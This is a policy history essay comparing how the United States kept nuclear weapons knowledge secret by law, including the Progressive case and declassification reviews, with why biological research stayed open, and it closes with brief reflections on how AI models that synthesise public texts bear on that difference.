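# Why nuclear knowledge proved controllable while biological knowledge did not, and what AI changes

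## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Since 1946 the United States has restricted information about nuclear weapons by law. It has no comparable law for knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and most of that knowledge is in textbooks, university courses and scientific journals. Security policy researchers often treat the two fields as opposite cases of what governments can do about dangerous knowledge. Artificial intelligence has made the comparison relevant again because models can explain and combine much of what people have written down.

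In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, an American magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication under the doctrine that such information is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. It did not argue that Morland had seen classified material or that anyone had stolen it. In court papers quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), government lawyers argued that the material would be secret even if Morland had worked out parts of it himself. A federal judge blocked publication, and the government dropped the case only after another publisher printed similar material.

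In 2001, researchers at the Australian National University who were looking for a way to control wild mice reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and Chyba and Greninger (2004), in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, saw reason to suspect that a similar change to the smallpox virus could defeat the vaccine. If an American university had done the same work without a government contract, no official could have classified it. According to the National Academies' 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, US officials can classify only what government laboratories and contractors produce, apart from nuclear information and patent applications.

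### Three meanings of control

A dangerous technology can be "controllable" in three senses: the information needed to make a weapon stays secret, the ability to make one stays scarce regardless of what people know, or few weapons are built even though more could be. Nuclear and biological weapons differ most in secrecy and least in the number of weapons.

Nuclear secrecy has a legally defined core, and biology has no equivalent. The current US rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), call this core Restricted Data. It covers information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. New information that fits the definition is classified until the Department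 of Energy decides otherwise. Much of nuclear science lies outside the core. The same rules presume that basic science, including physics and biology, is unclassified, as are general descriptions of how facilities produce nuclear material. Scientists around the world understand the principles of a warhead, as the National Academies point out, and the secrecy applies to the details.

Capability depends on materials, equipment and skilled people as well as information. Every country that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2004 had needed a state programme, and Chyba and Greninger judged that even the most accessible technology for producing the material, the gas centrifuge, was beyond the reach of any non-state group. The National Academies, however, thought that many laboratories could produce enough of a pathogen to cause illness, panic and economic damage. This gap in capability is wide, but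 it is narrower than the gap in secrecy because a pathogen, once produced, must still be made into a weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and some members with scientific training, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 failed because it had obtained a generally harmless vaccine strain and never mastered dispersal.

Counting the countries with weapons gives a different picture again. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Chyba and Greninger counted eight or nine in 2004, and there are nine today. For biological weapons, Tucker (2002) reported that researchers believed, with support from US government assessments, that about twelve countries had active programmes. The two figures are close, but the nuclear one is a count of arsenals, most of which their owners have announced or tested, while the biological one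 is a count of suspected programmes. It included Iraq, where American investigators found no active biological programme after the 2003 invasion. Suspicions can also underestimate a programme, as with the very large one that the Soviet Union secretly built after signing the treaty that banned it.

Chyba and Greninger called the number of non-state groups that had ever attempted a biological attack remarkably small, and they could not tell how much this reflected a lack of means and how much a lack of desire. If few states and groups want biological weapons, the small number of weapons is no evidence that anyone has controlled the knowledge or the materials. The essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* focuses on incentives because its editors expect controls on materials or knowledge to be hard to apply to states. The common claim that biological knowledge "proved uncontrollable" is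 therefore strong if it means that the knowledge could not be kept secret, weaker if it means that the capability to make weapons could not be limited, and doubtful if it means that the weapons themselves could not be.

### Materials, organisms and skills

Every nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variant that a uranium bomb depends on. Enrichment raises that share, modestly for most reactor fuel and much further for a weapon. Uranium's variants behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the established methods separate them by a tiny difference in mass, which takes an industrial plant. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors produce it, and another plant must separate it from the used fuel. Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon must make, buy or steal one of these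 two materials. Fissile material is therefore a chokepoint, a step that every route to a weapon must pass through and where governments can apply controls.

Pathogens, the organisms that cause disease, offer no equivalent. The Arms Control Association's *Preventing the Misuse of Pathogens* (2003) compares the two kinds of material. Inspectors can measure a stock of fissile material, track it and detect its radiation from a distance. In 2003 they had no way to detect a pathogen from a distance. Inventories of pathogens are also unreliable because pathogens reproduce, so someone can remove a trace without the recorded stock appearing to change. Two fissile materials are suitable for weapons, compared with more than twenty pathogens. Most of those pathogens occur in nature, though wild strains vary widely in their ability to cause disease and many would make poor weapons. Weapons-grade fissile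 material is kept at a limited number of military sites, while hospitals, universities and drug companies routinely handle pathogens.

Biologists obtain organisms in quantity by culturing them, which means letting bacteria multiply in a nutrient medium or viruses in living cells. Vaccine production and hospital diagnosis both rely on this. Synthesis, a newer method, builds an organism's genetic material chemically from a known sequence instead of copying it from a living specimen. In 2002, a team at the State University of New York reported the first infectious poliovirus made this way, after three years of work. A year later, another group needed two weeks for a virus of comparable size, according to Chyba and Greninger. They considered smallpox, with a genome some 25 times as large, a fundamentally harder problem. Companies now sell DNA to order, and many check both the order and the customer's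 identity. These checks, known as synthesis screening, are one of the few things in biology that resemble a chokepoint.

Using materials also takes knowledge, which can be explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge is what people can set down in texts, drawings, equations or code. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and from one another, and that documents do not convey. In *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, a 2016 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans gives the example of a scientist who reads that colleagues used a method but can do little with the information, having never used the method. Evans argues that American policy has gone wrong by treating knowledge as a set of separate facts that a government can release or withhold one by one. He applies this criticism to nuclear classification as well as to biology, though he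 allows that the approach works better inside a weapons laboratory, where officials can more easily tell which facts are worrying.

His distinction implies that secrecy has limits, because a government can classify a drawing but not a technician's feel for a process. It may not have to, as long as only a few people have that feel and they work at secured sites.

### The two treaties

International control rests on a different treaty for each kind of weapon. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which agree to pursue disarmament, while the other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty also promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

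States without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, the inspections and material accounting run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state declares its nuclear material and reports changes in its stocks, and inspectors check the declarations by visiting plants, measuring samples, and using seals and cameras. The method depends on fissile material being a physical substance, so that inspectors can compare what entered a plant with what left it. It is less effective at detecting undeclared plants.

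The treaty is under strain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. Delegates could at least argue over an inspector's findings, and much of their final dispute concerned Iran. The United States and Britain accused Iran of refusing to cooperate with the agency, and Iran rejected the charge.

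Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have no such findings to argue over. The convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and bans the development, production, stockpiling and acquisition of biological weapons. Because the same organisms are used in medicine, the ban depends on purpose, and a state may hold them in types and quantities that peaceful or protective work justifies. The convention has no verification regime, meaning no inspectorate and no routine procedure for checking that members comply. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in July 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Bush administration called the convention "inherently unverifiable". Members exchange voluntary reports to build confidence, but according to the Arms Control Association, only a minority had been sending them by 2003.

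A working group of member states has a mandate to develop measures, possibly legally binding, on compliance and verification, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. CBW Events (2026), a record of diplomatic meetings on chemical and biological weapons, still lists the topic as under discussion. In December 2026, The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had told the same group that the convention provides no way to verify compliance.

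Neither the NPT nor the Biological Weapons Convention makes scientific information secret. The NPT aims to limit states' capability by applying IAEA safeguards to nuclear materials, while the Convention seeks to influence what states choose to do. Secrecy comes from national law, which in the United States means the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its successor.

### The usual explanation and what it predicts

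People usually cite three differences to explain why the two fields diverged. The National Academies discussed all three in 2004, when they advised against mandatory controls on biological information.

One difference is origin. American nuclear weapons research developed in government laboratories, funded mainly by the Departments of Defense and Energy. The life sciences developed in universities and companies, with money from the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and industry, and major universities refuse classified work on campus. If origin determines whether knowledge can be controlled, weapons knowledge that a government produced should stay secret in both fields, including the results of the American biological weapons programme at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which President Nixon ended. Leaks in the nuclear system should come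 from private work, as Morland's article did.

Nuclear and biological knowledge also differ in the materials needed to use them. Fissile material is scarce, while laboratory supplies are cheap. On this account, nuclear secrets can leak without leading to bombs, while a leak in biology puts a reader much closer to a usable result. The National Academies report that some scientists believe a small group with highly enriched uranium could build a crude bomb from knowledge that has long been public. If they are right, preventing nuclear terrorism depends almost entirely on guarding the uranium and very little on keeping designs secret, though specialists dispute what the main obstacle is.

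The third difference is between the research communities. Nuclear weapons designers form a small community vetted and authorised by the state. According to the National Academies, they accept limits on publishing in return for fairly secure jobs and a sense of serving national security. Life scientists are far more numerous, work in many places and have little experience of security agencies. In the early 2000s the American Society for Microbiology alone published about 6,000 papers a year in eleven journals, and estimates of the number of life-science journals worldwide ran from 10,000 to 20,000. If control depends on the community, it should become harder and more expensive as a field grows, and a small field should accept some restraint even without scarce materials. Cryptography, the study of codes, provides some support for this. Its researchers need little more than pencil and paper,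 yet many of them began voluntarily submitting papers to the US National Security Agency before publication.

State origin, scarce material and a small community could each plausibly explain why nuclear knowledge was easier to control. Nuclear weapons have all three and biology has none, so comparing the two fields alone cannot show which difference mattered. Cases with only some of these features are more informative. Fort Detrick had state sponsorship and secrecy without scarce materials, and Morland had a nuclear idea without clearance or uranium.

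AI would also affect these parts differently. A model cannot supply uranium, so if scarce material was the main nuclear barrier, AI should leave it in place. Models trained on public text will not normally have been trained on classified documents, but they might reconstruct some of the contents by reasoning, which would weaken a barrier that depends on where the knowledge originated. And if a model can help a beginner through problems that once required an experienced colleague, limiting the number of experts becomes less effective.

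### What counts as evidence

Laws and archives record what officials were entitled to restrict and what they tried to restrict, but they are poor evidence of whether the restrictions worked. In the Morland case, the Department of Energy told Congress that the law had worked, although the information was already in print. Accounts of stocks, plants and costs are more direct evidence of scarcity. Interviews with former weapons scientists are the main source on tacit knowledge, but the scientists may misremember or may still be bound to silence. Comparisons between countries and technologies help separate the three causes, but there are few cases.

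Experiments can examine the mechanism more directly. Researchers can ask people to work out a design from open sources, or to carry out a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. They can then repeat the exercise with an AI model to measure uplift, the gain over what people manage with other available resources. Nobody runs such a test through to a finished weapon, so its result always needs some extrapolation.

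Evidence of this kind already shapes what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several developers released models in 2025 with additional protections because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. The companies acted as a precaution, since failing to rule out such help is a weaker finding than demonstrating it. The protections also produce a record of what the filters on working systems block and let through. For the rarest events, such as a terrorist nuclear explosion, there is no record, so estimates come from expert judgement and formal models, which nobody can yet check against outcomes.

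## Statutes and archives: how nuclear information became secret by law

Nuclear secrecy in the United States began with university physicists. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, showed in December 1938 that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, and laboratories elsewhere soon confirmed the result. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré at Columbia University, feared a German bomb, and from February 1939 he pressed colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their papers. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history of American classification, describes how this attempt failed. Szilard could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, and the Americans disagreed among themselves. When they raised the matter with the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that they impose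 whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing.

By June 1940 the physicists had a committee, run by Gregory Breit of the National Academy of Sciences, that read papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. It promised to print these papers later under their original dates so that the authors would keep the credit for being first.

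One paper that physicists withheld that year reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Nobody can test that, but this is a rare case in which a specific withheld fact would have corrected a specific foreign mistake. The field was small enough for a few physicists and journal editors to manage this restraint without a statute or clearances.

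Civilians also imposed the first formal secrecy. The National Defense Research Committee, which put scientists to work on military problems from June 1940, gave its staff only the classified information their tasks required. Its leaders wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The Army took over the uranium work in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who headed what became the Manhattan Project, applied the same rule much more strictly. The project employed up to 125,000 people at a time, according to *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021). *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, reports his guess that about one per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the scientific director Robert Oppenheimer persuaded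 Groves to relax the rule for senior scientists, who needed to talk to one another to solve problems.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

The scientists who ran wartime secrecy saw the tightest restrictions as temporary. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the post-war law, introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Congress found that line hard to draw. In early 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the final version controlled nearly everything. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, writes that Groves leaked the news while a committee was drafting the bill, and that Restricted Data might otherwise never have existed. Roebke, reviewing the same book, treats Groves's part as credible speculation, so the story is only a reasonable guess about motive and timing.

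Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, anyone who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it. Anyone who disclosed it with only "reason to believe" that it would injure the country or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. Contractors had to keep Restricted Data from their employees until the FBI had investigated each person's character, associations and loyalty. This requirement created a community of people with security clearances, and Roebke reports that the FBI investigated more than 140,000 people in under two years.

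The Act controlled material as well as knowledge, although Shapin writes that it guarded only knowledge. It required licences for transferring uranium and thorium, reserved deposits on public land for the government, and barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from giving fissile material to any foreign government. Congress introduced both kinds of control at once, which is one reason the American record alone cannot show which mattered more.

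A second Atomic Energy Act replaced the first in 1954, and its definition of Restricted Data still applies. CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) reproduces the definition, which covers data on weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy.

Most American secrets are classified under a presidential executive order. Information that the government owns or controls becomes classified only when an authorised official decides that it meets the order's criteria. Restricted Data, by contrast, is born secret. It is classified from the moment it exists because of its subject matter, and officials decide only whether to release it.

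This is why the government did not have to allege a theft or a leak in the *Progressive* case, as the lawyer Goodale pointed out at the time in *Born Classified* (1979). The rule also applies to private individuals. Quist notes that someone without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The Act forbids communicating such an idea to unauthorised people, but not having it. Harris writes in *How nuclear information has been hidden* (2021) that the doctrine could in principle even cover work by scientists in allied countries.

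Practice has moved partway back towards ordinary classification. Since 1998, Department of Energy rules have required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally and in writing before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. A Secretary first made such a decision in 2001, for a laser enrichment process. An official review in 1997 recommended dropping the born-secret doctrine, but Congress kept it. In 2013 Congress gave officials a new power to return some weapon-design information to Restricted Data after they had moved it to a less strict category (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*).

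### What the government released and what escaped

Five days after Hiroshima, before the Atomic Energy Act was passed, the US government released the first official account of the bomb, a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it closely in Russian translation, according to Shapin. It described how the project was organised, the physics of chain reactions and the general methods of making fissile material, but left out how to build a bomb.

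Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, had written rules for what the Smyth Report could include, and Quist reproduces them. Information had to help readers understand the project or be of real use to scientists. Further grounds for including it were, among others, that competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it, or that a group of fifteen, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The last ground depends on how much work disclosure would save someone else, and researchers now measure uplift from AI models in much the same way.

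Tolman then chaired a committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer, that wrote the first declassification policy. They doubted that concealing scientific information could help national security in the long run. They saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought the same control would weaken the country disastrously after perhaps twenty.

By then much of the secret had already leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the project's British contingent, had passed extensive design information to the Soviet Union, though he seems to have known little about plutonium production. The Americans learned of this in early 1950, some months after the first Soviet test in August 1949. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's material to coordinate their investigations,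 to check their own results and as a goal, rather than as a blueprint.

Fuchs is a serious counterexample to the claim that state origin makes knowledge controllable. If the claim were right, leaks should come mainly from private work, but he leaked secrets while working with official approval at the centre of a state project. Many politicians at the time took his case as proof that the secret lay in documents. The trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, accused of belonging to the same Soviet spying effort, strengthened that view, and the scientists who stressed industrial plant and practical skill lost influence.

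### Why reactor science came out and weapons design did not

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed, in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations, that countries share the civilian uses of nuclear energy. The 1954 Act made this possible at home and abroad. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could declassify information only if publication would not "adversely affect" the common defence and security, a hard test to meet because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The 1954 Act allowed declassification if publication posed no "undue risk", so officials could weigh harm against benefit. The Commission also created a limited clearance for people who needed only the less sensitive material, which helped companies enter the field.

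Large reviews followed. Between April 1955 and February 1956, thirty-five scientists and engineers went through 30,773 secret reports at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. They declassified 10,916 and moved another 8,574 to a lower level of secrecy. A second review in 1957 released almost half of 18,677 documents. Quist's history, which includes the Department of Energy's own estimates from the mid-1990s, shows how differently officials treated the three limbs of the definition:

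| Subject | What officials had released |
|---|---|
| Weapons | About half of weapon technology by 1993 |
| Producing special nuclear material | Nearly all technology for isolating and handling plutonium by 1960; about half of uranium separation by 1989 |
| Producing energy | All information on civilian power by 1959 |

Half of a body of knowledge is hard to define, so the order and the dates are more informative than the percentages.

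The reasons for this order were partly commercial, since companies could not build power stations from information that their engineers were not allowed to read. The Commission also believed that American strength in the field lay largely outside the Commission, in industry and universities. When it decided what to release in 1950, it had asked whether publication would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. Reactor science often passed that test. Detailed weapons design could help an enemy a great deal and had hardly any civilian use, so withholding it did little harm to the economy.

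The same distinction appears in the rules on foreign cooperation. The President may authorise sharing Restricted Data about civilian reactors, and even about producing special nuclear material, with another country, but this permission does not cover the design or fabrication of weapons. A separate provision allows exchanges about weapons with a country that has already made substantial progress in developing them.

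The policy protected weapon design but released knowledge relevant to obtaining the scarce ingredient, since reactors make plutonium. Quist observes that the 1946 Act was based on the assumption that helping a country build reactors helped it towards weapons, and that Congress implicitly accepted this risk in the 1954 Act. The response was to inspect the material, which the IAEA later took on. Inspection was a reasonable bet for reactors because they are large and hold material that inspectors can count. Officials were more cautious about enrichment, which at the end of 1972 was still one of the few areas with significant classification, along with weapons and naval propulsion.

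### The *Progressive* case

For three decades after 1946, the government enforced the born-secret doctrine against private people mostly by asking them to comply. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on centrifuges at the Commission's request. Officials otherwise preferred to say "no comment" about what outsiders wrote, because censoring a passage would confirm that it was accurate.

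Morland, who had little training in physics, wrote his article for *The Progressive* by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia entries, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb. In February 1979 an editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told them he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could have uncovered such an important secret so easily.

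In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), the government argued that it could censor information from the public domain if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It also argued that the magazine's article contained a core that nobody had published before. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the material, and that the First Amendment did not allow the government to stop publication in peacetime based on conjecture.

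Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also required a large industrial base and a group of able scientists. But he worried that it might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid blind alleys. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction, an oversight that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also reasoned that if he wrongly ruled against the magazine, the error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war.

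Warren could not find some of the article's ideas in public sources, so his ruling did not depend only on Morland's having combined public facts. No court has decided whether the government may suppress a combination of facts that are all already public. This question has new importance now that AI models routinely combine public texts.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction after two weapons reports were found on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the three ideas that the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The reports had ended up there after the Commission began a huge review of old files, following the controversy over the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days,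 or roughly 470 documents per person per day. Congress's auditors later found that the reviewers had wrongly declassified 6 per cent of the documents they released there that year.

Warren, sitting in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, refused the request. He held that a mistaken declassification did not legally put the reports in the public domain, and that newspaper and magazine articles on the subject were too speculative to count as disclosure. His ruling kept the information legally secret even though he could not determine whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had already read the two reports.

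Warren had expected the case to reach the Supreme Court, but the government dropped it once the material was in print elsewhere. The appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October 1979 with a one-word entry (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine published the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Warren, the trial judge, had found the injunction compatible with the First Amendment, but only in a preliminary ruling that no higher court ever reviewed. Quist knows of no other case in which the government sued a private party who refused to keep Restricted Data secret. The law was extremely broad, but in practice it relied heavily on voluntary cooperation.

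The Federation of American Scientists, which urged both sides in the dispute to settle out of court, also warned that recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms, might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish.

### Did secrecy slow anyone down?

Wellerstein argues that secrecy achieved much less than its defenders assume. Written information is rarely enough to build a weapon, he says, because using it also takes the right skills and a huge industrial effort. He told D'Agostino that having or lacking written information usually doesn't explain why countries that sought nuclear weapons succeeded or failed. Politics, cost, treaties, allies, enemies and sabotage explain the failures better. In Shapin's account of the argument, the Soviet Union and China were both capable of developing the science themselves, even if spies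 helped. Wellerstein has even said that the United States could end all of its nuclear secrecy tomorrow without making the world measurably more dangerous.

Harris also describes the harm that secrecy did. It discouraged public debate about nuclear policy, and he believes this contributed to the enormous size of the Cold War stockpile. Officials sometimes used secrecy for purposes unrelated to foreign enemies. In the late 1940s, the Commission withheld records of wartime radiation experiments on people, citing reasons that included public relations and the risk of lawsuits. In the worst of the concealed experiments, Harris writes, doctors injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their knowledge or consent.

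Defenders of secrecy can accept most of this and still argue that delay is valuable. If a missing fact adds a year or a large expense to a foreign programme, diplomats have longer to stop it. Wellerstein said that he did not find the argument "crazy", only hard to support with evidence. In 1997 the government's own reviewers concluded that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a country's first nuclear weapon, and that it can add significantly to the cost and time of developing more advanced ones. That is close to Warren's reasoning in 1979, and it suggests that secrecy is most likely to help against a state trying to move from a first bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Such a state already has material and plants, so design information may be what it lacks, whereas a group without fissile material would have to obtain that first.

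The disagreement is about how long secrecy delayed other countries' bombs, and the Soviet case does not settle it. After the war, some scientists predicted that another country might have a bomb within about five years. The Soviet Union took four, but it had Fuchs's information and the Smyth Report. Nobody can say how long it would have taken without them, or how much sooner it would have succeeded if the United States had published everything.

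Wellerstein's claim that secrecy made no measurable difference is also hard to prove. If withholding a fact delayed foreign designers by several months, the delay would leave little trace in American files, which are his main source. Those files are very good evidence of what officials wanted to hide and how they hid it. The government once sent him two copies of the same classification guide with different passages deleted by different censors, and he could sometimes read the whole text by combining them. Most of the deleted material was dull technical detail.

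Even the official list of released information has limits as evidence. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999) catalogues decades of declassification decisions, but notes that news of them mostly went to classification officers and seldom reached the public. Each date shows when officials became willing to release a fact, which may be years before or after a foreign engineer learned it. To measure how long secrecy delayed foreign programmes, historians would need those programmes' records to show what their designers did not know, for how long, and whether they were waiting for uranium or plutonium anyway.

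## Policy records: how biological research stayed open

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all developed biological weapons in secret programmes that they funded and ran. Yet biological knowledge is much less controlled than nuclear weapons design, which suggests that state origin is not enough to keep knowledge under control.

The Soviet programme was the largest. At its peak it employed some 65,000 people, according to Elisa Harris in *Dual-Use Threats*, a study of how governments try to control biology. They worked in dozens of facilities belonging to the KGB, the science academies and several ministries. Outsiders began to grasp the programme's scale only when some of its scientists defected in the late 1980s. Britain ran its programme from Porton Down, a military site in southern England, and tested anthrax on a Scottish island during the Second World War. The American programme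 at Fort Detrick lasted until 1970.

These governments could hide which organisms they had chosen, what they had done to them and how they planned to deliver them, but not how bacteria grow or how infections spread. Doctors, vets, farmers and vaccine makers already used that knowledge every day. Elisa Harris counts fewer than two dozen agents that national programmes developed and accepted as weapons during the Cold War, and civilians had their own reasons to study most of the diseases involved.

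Funding patterns also helped keep biological research open. According to *Information Restriction and Control Regimes*, a chapter of a 2004 National Academies report, Fort Detrick accounted for only a small part of federal spending on basic life science, and its secrecy tended to cut it off from other biologists. When the armed services funded oceanography, which has a large biological side, the field shifted away from biology towards the physical sciences that military programme managers understood.

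Civilian research provided cover for the Soviet biological weapons programme, whereas a plutonium plant is much harder to disguise. Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian branch, worked on human pathogens in facilities that also did pharmaceutical and industrial research.

State origin therefore explains less than people usually claim. In either field, a state can keep control of what it alone has produced, at least for a while. The American government produced a large share of early nuclear technology and could restrict it before anyone else had a stake in it, whereas in biology others had a stake before the government could impose restrictions.

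### From Asilomar to NSDD-189

Biologists had their first major dispute about dangerous research in the 1970s, over recombinant DNA. Critics wanted regulation, and scientists responded with a voluntary moratorium. In 1975 they met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. According to *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report to Congress, the scientists agreed to keep the moratorium for some experiments and require stricter containment for others. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its rules on that agreement.

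Those rules governed how laboratories contained organisms, but not what they published. The organisers had left biological warfare off the agenda and concentrated on accidents, so the arrangement biologists reached with the government was about safety. It has lasted well. NIH did not propose replacing the guidelines until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) outlined a policy that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work.

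The next dispute was mainly about physics, computing and engineering. Defence officials had noticed in the 1970s that export controls could stop machines at the border but not ideas. In the early 1980s the Defense Department tried to limit what foreign students and scientists could hear in American classrooms and at conferences. The National Academy of Sciences responded in 1982 with the Corson report, named after its chair, Dale Corson. The report argued that openness makes a country safer in the long run, because scientists check one another's results, avoid repeating work and get ideas from what others publish.

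The Corson report recommended no restrictions on the vast majority of research. It accepted classification for government-supported work that would clearly lead to military products within a short time. For the grey area, it suggested two mild conditions: foreign nationals would not take part directly, and the government could read papers before publication but could not change them.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in 1985, kept this scheme's categories of classified and unrestricted research but dropped the one between them. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial development or proprietary research. An agency must decide before awarding a grant whether the results need classification, and it must review its grants periodically. It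 may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified research unless a statute authorizes it.

Export law reinforces this. According to the Congressional Research Service, export controls do not apply to the results of fundamental research unless the government reviews them before publication. A university that let an agency vet its papers could therefore lose the exemption, which is a good reason to refuse even the light review Corson had suggested.

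In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans sees the directive, NSDD-189, as the second founding document of American policy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had made classification an acceptable way to control scientific information, and NSDD-189 made it the only acceptable way. A microbiologist at a university that refuses classified work can therefore either publish freely or do the work elsewhere. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, weeks after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people.

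### Lists of organisms and lists of experiments

Congress responded to the anthrax letters by regulating organisms. Under the select agent rules, which it expanded in 2001 and 2002, any institution or person that possesses, uses or transfers a listed pathogen or toxin must register and undergo screening. The law also exempts information about who holds these agents from public disclosure. This created something like a cleared community in American biology, but the clearance covers access to the agents, and anyone can still read the papers about them. The National Academies reported that the rules led some laboratories to destroy archived samples and exchange fewer materials with colleagues.

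Meanwhile, journals kept publishing sensitive research. *Nature* published the genome of the plague bacterium in October 2001 and that of the anthrax bacterium later. Eckard Wimmer, who led the team that built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, said his experiment proved that terrorists could make such agents without access to dangerous microbes. The National Academy of Sciences' journal published an article on how someone might attack the milk supply, even though a senior federal health official had said he regretted the decision and warned that his department would have to deal with the consequences if the Academy was wrong.

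Journal editors set up their own checks. In February 2003 the editors of 32 leading journals issued a joint policy on papers that could be misused. The American Society for Microbiology refused to cut methods sections, but it asked reviewers to consider security. In 2002 it received 13,929 manuscripts, gave 313 special screening because they dealt with select agents, and sent two to its full publications board. In the first seven months of 2003 it screened 262 and sent none to the board. Worrying papers may be very rare, or reviewers may not recognise them. Evans points out that most journals and universities have nobody with the training or the access to threat information needed to recognise them.

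The 2004 report by the National Academies is often called the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee rejected mandatory controls on information and proposed that scientists review risky work themselves, using the biosafety committees that research institutions already had. It identified seven types of experiment that warranted closer review. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which in 2007 coined the term "dual-use research of concern" for the small share of life science research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

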